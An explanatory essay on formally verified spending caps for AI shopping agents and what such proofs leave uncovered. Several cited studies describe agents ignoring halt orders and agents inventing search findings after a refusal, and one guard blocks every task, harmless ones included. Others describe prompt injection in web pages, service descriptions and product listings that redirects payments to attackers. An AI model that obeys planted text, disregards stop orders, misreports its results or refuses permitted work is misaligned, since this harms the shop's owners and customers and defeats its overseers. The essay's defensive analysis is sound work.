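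Right after the grant, $A = B$ and $P = 0$. Each payment moves $x$ from $A$ to $P$, and a refused or failed call changes nothing, so $P$ never exceeds $B$. This is the same induction over calls as in the crowdfunding contract, and the proof technique from token sales applies most directly here. The contract sends an exact amount, so it needs no reservation or settlement. The blockchain orders all calls, so simultaneous requests cause no problems. The agent's key works only for `spend`, so the agent has no other way to access this money.

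Programmers have already verified much of this. ERC-20, the most widely used standard for tokens on Ethereum, includes allowances. OpenZeppelin, whose contract code many projects reuse, publishes formal rules for its ERC-20 token that a verification tool, Certora Prover, can check. One rule requires that a payment fit within the allowance and reduce it by exactly the amount paid. The exception is an allowance set to the largest possible number, which the contract treats as unlimited and never reduces. Many applications ask for an unlimited allowance, and an owner who agrees has no cap on what the application can spend.

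Changing an allowance can also let the agent spend more than the owner intended. If the owner reduces it from 300 dollars to 200, and the agent spends the 300 just before the change takes effect, the agent can then spend the new 200 as well, for a total of 500. Both functions worked correctly, but the invariant covers only one grant. The ERC-20 standard warns of this and recommends setting the allowance to zero first. The agent may still spend the 300 before the reset, but the owner can see that before granting any more.

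| Place of the limit | Who holds the keys | Who can change the limit | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own program | The program | Anyone who can edit the program, possibly the agent | Code that calls the provider directly |
| Proxy | The proxy | The shop's administrators | Connections that avoid the proxy |
| Payment company | The payment company | The shop's administrators, ideally two together | Payments through other companies |
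| Smart-contract wallet | The contract holds the money, and the agent's key can spend only the allowance | Whoever has the owner's key | Money outside the wallet |

A model provider can enforce a limit, as a payment company can, but the shop still holds the key that identifies its account. If that key leaks, the provider's limit also applies to the thief's calls.

The wallet gives the strongest guarantee but covers the fewest purchases, because it works only with sellers who accept digital tokens. It can't cap a courier's invoice or a cloud bill. Fireblocks warns that token payments are irreversible, so a mistaken payment within the allowance is lost unless the recipient returns it. The owner's key must be somewhere the agent can't reach, or the agent can raise its own allowance.

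### From the verified model to the running program

All of these limits are programs, so a proof helps only if the program that runs matches the program in the proof. For the launchpad, that match depends on an expert comparing the Rust program with the Dafny model by hand.

That comparison is difficult because Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while Rust's largest built-in integers stop at about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Many tokens have 18 decimal places, so a deposit of 1,000 tokens is $10^{21}$ of the smallest units. If the other number in the price calculation is $10^{18}$, the product is $10^{39}$, which doesn't fit. A line-by-line translation of the Dafny formula would therefore look right but fail on an ordinary deposit. A careful programmer would use a larger type, but the Dafny proof doesn't require one.

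The model can also leave out the behavior that causes a bug. Ukhanov mentions a reentrancy problem with withdrawals that was found during the launchpad's development. The Dafny model couldn't have revealed it, because the model treats each operation as a calculation that no other call can interrupt.

One way to avoid translating by hand is to generate the final program from the verified one. In 2025, Ukhanov knew of no trusted, production-ready translator from Dafny to Rust, and such a translator would also have to support NEAR, the launchpad's blockchain. Annenkov, Milo and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq*, built a similar translator from Coq to two smart-contract languages. It removes the parts of a program that matter only to the proof, then unused arguments, and finally writes the result in the target language. Only the first two steps have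 machine-checked proofs, so the last must be trusted, along with Coq itself and the tool that reads programs from Coq. The last step also replaces some of Coq's functions, such as those for lists, with the target language's built-in ones, and a wrong replacement could change what the contract does.

Verus instead lets programmers write preconditions, postconditions and invariants directly in the Rust code. The solver checks the same code that the compiler uses to build the program, so nobody has to compare two versions. When Ukhanov considered it, Verus was less mature than Dafny and had limited editor support, which made complicated rules hard to debug. These drawbacks matter much less for something as small as the shop's ledger than for a whole launchpad.

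AWS chose a third approach for Cedar. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) explains that engineers write a formal model, prove properties of it, and test whether the Rust program behaves the same way. The model is now in Lean. The tests run large numbers of randomly generated rules and requests through both the model and the program and compare the decisions. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the proofs exposed 4 bugs and the random tests another 21, which is a strong argument for doing both.

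The shop could test its ledger the same way, by sending random series of reservations and settlements to both the Dafny and production versions and comparing the totals after each step. But the tests can only find bugs that their inputs trigger, so they will never find an overflow if no test amount exceeds 1,000 dollars.

Even verified Rust code has to go through a compiler. Khan conjectures, but does not prove, that the compiled program keeps the guarantees of the source code. A fault in the compiler or the program's task scheduler could break them. Khan saw no violation in any experiment, which is encouraging but isn't proof. This gap seems less worrying than a translation by hand, which only the shop's own staff will examine. Many programmers use the Rust compiler every day and report its faults.

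### Where verified systems have failed

The best evidence about these gaps comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a 2017 paper by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues. They reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that have machine-checked proofs and run on several computers cooperating over a network. They found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results, and others made the verification itself unreliable.

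Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other programs. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols. They then built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code. These tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The study is a useful guide to where the shop should look for such bugs. It covered only three research systems, so it can't show how often they occur, and it wasn't designed to compare verified programs with ordinary ones. The wrapper's connecting code reads the model's request, stores the ledger in a database, contacts the payment company and interprets its bills. If that code misread an amount or lost an entry in a crash, the cap would break even though the proof was still valid. Testing that code is probably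 a better use of the shop's time than proving more properties of the ledger.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs now takes much less effort than it used to. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models to write verified versions of 37 algorithms, mostly about graphs. The results contain more than 74,000 lines of Dafny code and 2,351 lemmas, and many of the proofs took a few hours to a few days. The largest, for an algorithm that tests whether a graph stays connected when any two of its points are removed, took 14 days. The researchers know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm. Another project took 123 days, partly because it stalled until they developed new techniques.

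A person reviews the preconditions and postconditions before the proof begins. The software then locks them and every definition they depend on, because changing a definition could weaken the theorem without changing its text. It also rejects proofs that contain unjustified assumptions. With these checks in place, the researchers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, because Dafny checks the proof.

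However, Wesselink and colleagues wrote new programs from published descriptions of algorithms, and they excluded existing programs and low-level details such as memory management. Their results therefore don't show that a model can verify a wrapper already running in production. They suggest the shop would do better to write a new ledger in a verified language and have a model update the proof whenever the code changes.

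The ledger's proof takes only a few lines, so making proofs easier to write helps more with the surrounding code, such as the code that restores open reservations after a crash. A model could extend the proof to that code, but it can't prove that the courier's bill is correct or that nobody left a password in a shared folder.

A proof that takes less effort still doesn't show whether the rules are the right ones. Mondl and colleagues had language models turn 88 written safety rules for medical agents into Cedar rules. Cedar's tools checked the results for errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether they matched the original text. The researchers then applied the rules to recorded runs of a medical benchmark. In one set of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, agents tried to change a patient's record in 86 runs, and the rules blocked 85 of those.

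They present the high rate as evidence that the rules cover more of the written policy than earlier handwritten rules did, but they didn't measure how much useful work an agent could still do under the rules. Many of the runs may have broken the policy, for instance by changing a record without asking for confirmation. Someone who knows the clinic would have to read the rules and decide whether those 85 runs should have gone through.

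## What a model can still do within its limits

Suppose the shop's ledger is correct, no charge exceeds its reservation, nothing bypasses the wrapper, and the deployed code matches the proof. The cap is 500 dollars a day. A customer wants to return a sofa, and the assistant searches the web for a courier. One page contains an instruction for AI agents to send a refundable deposit of 499 dollars to a listed account before booking, and the assistant requests the payment.

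The wrapper confirms that 499 is no more than the 500 dollars still free, reserves the money and pays. The charge equals the reservation, so the ledger ends the day with

$$S + R = 499 + 0 \le 500.$$

Every check passed, the invariant held throughout, and a fraudster has 499 dollars.

Attacks like this work in tests. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a payment service while booking a business trip. The service's description includes a "compliance note" telling agents to route payments, supposedly for audit purposes, through an account that belongs to the attacker. Several widely used commercial models followed the note, and the payment went through with valid signatures and a normal-looking audit trail. Other models, including the small Claude 3 Haiku, detected the trick and refused.

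### What the cap guarantees

The cap limits how much the shop can lose, in the unit that the ledger counts, for one ledger and one period. With $k$ separate ledgers and $n$ periods, the limit on the loss $L$ is

$$L \le k \cdot n \cdot B.$$

Five assistants with their own 500-dollar daily caps could lose 75,000 dollars in 30 days. This is plausible because the same web page can mislead all five every day. A single shared ledger with one 500-dollar daily cap would limit the loss to 15,000 dollars. The loss also depends on how soon somebody looks at the payments. If the shop reviews them every evening, it can lose one day's budget before anyone notices, and if it reviews them weekly, it can lose seven.

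So the cap should be an amount the shop can afford to lose completely, even if it would like the assistant to spend more. This is still much better than having no cap, because the same web page could then empty the bank account.

### Acting with somebody else's authority

A hostile caller of a smart contract acts on its own behalf. The crowdfunding contract's `Claim` function pays callers only what they donated, so an attacker who calls it a thousand times gets back only their own money. Because the shop's assistant acts with the shop's authority, a fraudster can misuse that authority through a page the assistant reads, without an account, a password or a bug in the wrapper. The wrapper receives the same request whether it originated with the shop's manager or the fraudster.

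Under Zhou and Zhang's distinction, a document may supply facts for a decision without having any authority to approve it. This distinction would help here, but it is hard to enforce because a useful assistant has to act on what it reads. For example, if it pays an invoice, it pays the amount that the invoice's author wrote.

Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, makes the distinction precise by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the same documents, but never obeys instructions hidden in them. The real agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can make it do only what they could also make the reference agent do. In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email", and the invoice contains a hidden instruction. The last column adds the effect of a £500 cap, assuming the invoice is for £100.

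| Hidden instruction | Could the reference do the same? | Relative integrity | Cap of £500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the payee to Mallory | Yes, if the invoice named Mallory as payee | Accepts | Allows |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | No, it pays only once | Rejects | Refuses, but would allow £300 |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | No, it never deletes anything | Rejects | Allows |

Relative integrity allows the changed payee because an attacker who writes the invoice can already put any name in the payee field, so the hidden instruction gains the attacker nothing. The weakness is in the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names, and the remedy is a separate check on payees. Dongol's theorems have machine-checked proofs, but they assume that the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted. They don't cover the shop's assistant, which chooses its next step as it reads.

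Some models are much easier than others to steer with planted text. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where agents shop for customers and some businesses plant instructions in their descriptions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the planted text often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. It had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tests a shopping agent that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's payment protocol, AP2. The agent ranked basketball shoes sensibly without an attack, but when one product's description contained a hidden instruction, it ranked that product first in all ten trials.

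These results are a good reason for the shop to choose a model that resists planted text, but the proof can't use them as a premise, because a model that resisted every attack in last year's tests may still fail against a new one.

An agent can also waste money without any attacker. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested accepted the first offer it received in 60 to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. A courier that replies first could therefore overcharge the assistant all year without ever exceeding the cap.

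### Harm that costs almost nothing

A dollar cap doesn't restrict actions that cost no dollars, such as deleting Bob's email. In a second experiment by Debi and colleagues, a malicious user asked the shopping agent for other customers' stored details and, with no money changing hands, got them in two of ten trials. Even with a separate budget for emails, the agent could send the customer list to a competitor in a single email.

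Rules can also miss what the user meant. Shivakumar and colleagues work through a request to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. Their first set of rules allowed one message, only to Alice's address, and only with data labelled Public. The agent could still send Alice any public text, because no rule required the text to come from the report. They then required the text to come from the function that removes private fields. An attacker's document passed through the same function, satisfied the new rule, and used up the only permitted release. A further rule limiting which documents the function's input may come from stopped this, while still allowing all six legitimate orders of the steps.

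Each of those rules was simple to check once somebody had thought of it. As Shivakumar and colleagues point out, the monitor can't enforce a requirement that is missing from its rules. The shop has the same problem. Its manager wants to spend no more than 500 dollars, but also to pay only couriers that exist and not to pay twice the usual price. The ledger contains neither of those last two requirements.

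### A wrapper that refuses everything

The cap is a safety property, so a wrapper that refused every request would satisfy it. A *liveness* property requires something good to happen eventually, for example that every customer who is owed a refund receives it. Proving the cap does not show that customers will receive the refunds they are owed.

When most of the tasks in a test should be blocked, the score can't distinguish a careful guard from one that blocks everything. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several guards for agents on 359 tasks, of which 303 called for a block and 56 were harmless. A simple text filter blocked all 359 and scored 84.4%. The researchers' own system, also called FAVA, uses a solver to check each action against rules. It got the same score and let through only two of the 56 harmless tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they chose security over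 usefulness. On another set of 190 cases, FAVA made no mistakes in either direction, so its caution depends on how clear the evidence is.

The shop can prove a little more about its ledger, namely that it never refuses a valid request that fits:

$$r \in \mathbb{Z}, \quad 1 \le r \le B - S - R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{reserve}(r) \text{ succeeds.}$$

This follows from the code and rules out the wrapper that always refuses. It still doesn't ensure that customers get their refunds, because the assistant might never request them or might spend the budget on something else first. The payment to the fraudster leaves one dollar, so the wrapper correctly refuses every 40-dollar refund for the rest of the day.

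### Budgets that run out before the task is done

Many agents waste their budgets even when nobody is attacking them. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising medical evidence, 43 of 160 runs reached a limit of 40 messages without submitting an answer. Three of the four agents accounted for 42 of these failures, often because they just kept searching. When the researchers reran those 42 cases with a limit of 80 messages, 20 finished after more than 40 messages, 15 finished within 40, and 7 ran out again. So the original limit was too low for about half of these runs, and about a third had failed by chance.

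One remedy is to tell the agent how much of its budget is left. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. They compared the budget message with a placebo, a sentence of similar length saying that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. An open coding model tried to repair 136 small programs, four times each, under five conditions. The cap allowed about two attempts, and the software blocked any call that could exceed the remaining budget, as the shop's ledger does.

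| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no message | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap enforced, no message | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap enforced, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task by more than 90%. Much of that reduction came from using fewer tokens on hopeless runs. Without a cap, a quarter of the runs continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these must account for most of the tokens in the first row.

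Telling the agent its budget didn't help. The agent did 2.8 points worse than with a placebo, an irrelevant sentence, though the difference could be chance. Without the placebo, the researchers would have compared 57.9% with the budget message to 53.5% with no message, and credited the budget message with an improvement that the irrelevant sentence also produced. A countdown after every turn made no difference either. The experiment used small open models on short tasks, so larger models on longer tasks may respond differently.

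*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports the opposite result for search agents. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see how many tool calls remained, it chose different strategies for large and small budgets, and results improved across several models and benchmarks. Nabi and colleagues suggest that such a difference may arise because an agent can count its remaining calls exactly but can't reliably predict how many tokens it will use.

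Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured those predictions in *BAGEN*. They recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, then replayed each run up to every turn and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. Underestimates were more common than overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task type. In runs that eventually failed, the models mostly still predicted that the task was feasible after using 60% of the budget, and predicted that it was impossible only in the last fifth.

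Late warnings still have some value. Stopping a run as soon as the model called the task impossible saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The shop could add such a rule without changing the proof, since stopping early never raises spending. It should also make sure that a run that hits its cap still delivers its partial work. SWE-agent, a programming agent that Nabi and colleagues describe, automatically submits the edits it has made so far when its budget runs out.

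### How agents react to a refusal

After a refusal, the model chooses what to do next, and it doesn't always stop. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, gave agents questions to research after removing every passage that contained the answer. Normally the search tool returned irrelevant passages, but in one version it replied that it had found nothing reliable. That reply raised the average share of "I don't know" answers from 24% to 84% for two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they answered from memory instead. They were right 39% of the time. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never gave up. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

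The results come from failed searches rather than refused payments, but they suggest that if the wrapper blocks a refund, the assistant might still tell the customer that the money is on its way. The wording and position of the message matter. Haiku gave up much more often when the refusal message included a suggestion to answer "unknown", while the two larger Claude models responded better to an instruction in the system prompt. It would be safer to have ordinary code send refund confirmations, and only after the ledger has settled the payment.

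Asking an agent to stop is even less reliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) interrupted agents with an order to halt while they were checking a server's health. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini finished the job in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and they carried on even when it appeared in the conversation and they acknowledged it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. These are older models. Ordinary code that ended the loop stopped all 120 runs across six models, so if the manager notices the fraudster's payment at noon, the switch that halts further spending should be in the wrapper.

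### The dispute over proofs

Researchers disagree about whether proofs can make AI systems safe. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as drug companies can't sell medicines without them. Steve Omohundro, who has written on the subject with Tegmark, doesn't expect to verify large language models directly and instead proposes a *gatekeeper* between the model and the world. The model may run any computation, but the gatekeeper lets a solution through only if the model submits a valid proof that it meets the specification. The shop's wrapper is a simpler gatekeeper that needs no proof from the model, because it can check an amount against the budget itself.

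According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), a guarantee needs a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to that model. For the budget cap, the specification is $S + R \le B$ and the verifier is Dafny. The world model is little more than the assumption that every charge stays within its reservation and that no money leaves by another route.

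Dickson (2024) challenges the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, software could rarely get data accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. This objection applies to the assumptions about charges, because nobody can derive next month's exchange rate, a hotel's late fees or a complete list of the passwords the assistant might find from a set of rules. It doesn't affect the ledger's invariant, which needs only whole-number arithmetic.

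Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, it can give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, as long as that limit is correct. A reservation is a model of this kind, because it puts an upper limit of 300 dollars on the courier's charge without predicting the price. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. The cap doesn't require a model of how a web page persuades an agent, because it covers every possible request.

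Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that a specification can include probabilities, so advocates don't have to promise a failure rate of zero. The shop could aim for at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that late fees push the total past 500 dollars. It would then need reliable data on late fees, so a milder version of Dickson's objection would still apply.

A commenter on Dickson's essay argues that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but can't prove that its ordinary network traffic won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The second proof would have to describe every way that the rest of the world could come to harm. The cap is like the rule about the motors, while "no payment harms the shop" is like the rule about the database. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing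 that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, so better engineering won't remove them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood systems when they discuss whether proofs are feasible, but to powerful general AI when they discuss why proofs matter. He calls the programme "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's essay. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using AI to write verified software but says that it doesn't replace work on AI safety.

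Agenra and Tether now put proved checks in front of working agents, so the charge of vaporware no longer fits narrow rules. Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it has come true. The advocates have the better argument on the cap itself, because the specification is one line, the proof is short, and the result holds against any model. But concluding from this that the assistant is safe would be the switch that Hatfield-Dodds describes.

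### Lists, approvals and smaller caps

A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the 499-dollar payment, because the fraudster's account wouldn't have been on it. Omohundro suggests the same approach for machines that make DNA. Experts decide which sequences are safe, and the gatekeeper checks only whether a sequence is on their list. For refunds, the wrapper can take the recipient from the order. Agenra can take an address from a designated directory, so text in an email can't replace it. However, a compromised directory would still supply the wrong address.

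A list makes the assistant less flexible. The assistant can't book a new courier at short notice, even if the usual ones are full, until somebody has checked the company and added it. The list also doesn't protect against a dishonest business that is already on it, like the seller with the hidden instruction in its shoe description.

A person who approves a purchase can catch a strange recipient, but sees only what the agent proposes. In AP2, the user approves the request, the shopping cart and the payment. A user who sees a reasonable pair of shoes at a reasonable price has no reason to suspect that planted text put them at the top of the ranking.

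Frequent approvals also take time, which tempts people to automate them. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, offers several ways to handle a denied request. In one, a language model works out which permissions are missing and the user confirms them. In another, called YOLO, the new permissions take effect without confirmation and the agent retries until it succeeds. The paper warns that planted text could manipulate the model that grants permissions. A budget cap that rises this way would no longer limit the agent's spending.

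Most shops would ask for approval only above some amount, say 200 dollars. The fraudster can then request 199, 199 and 101 dollars and collect 499 without anyone's approval. The remedy is a second ledger that covers only unapproved payments:

$$\sum_{\text{unapproved}} c_i \;\le\; A, \qquad \sum_{\text{all}} c_i \;\le\; B.$$

With $A = 100$ and $B = 500$, the assistant can pay two 40-dollar refunds on its own, and a person has to approve any refund that would take the unapproved total past 100 dollars. Planted text alone can then cost the shop at most 100 dollars a day, but on a day with twelve 40-dollar refunds, a person has to approve ten of them.

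A smaller cap lowers the possible loss in direct proportion and needs no list or reviewer, but it also stops useful work. With a 50-dollar cap, the assistant can't book a 300-dollar courier. In a separate set of repair tasks, Nabi and colleagues found a success rate of 63% when the cap covered one attempt, 71% when it covered two and 82% when it covered four.

The shop could instead give each task its own budget within the daily cap, for example 40 dollars for a complaint about a 40-dollar order. A single hijacked conversation then costs the shop at most 40 dollars, although an attacker who starts many conversations can still use up the daily cap. This works when ordinary code can read the right amount from the order. It works less well for open-ended tasks, because the shop would have to guess the cost, and a model's own estimate would probably be too low.
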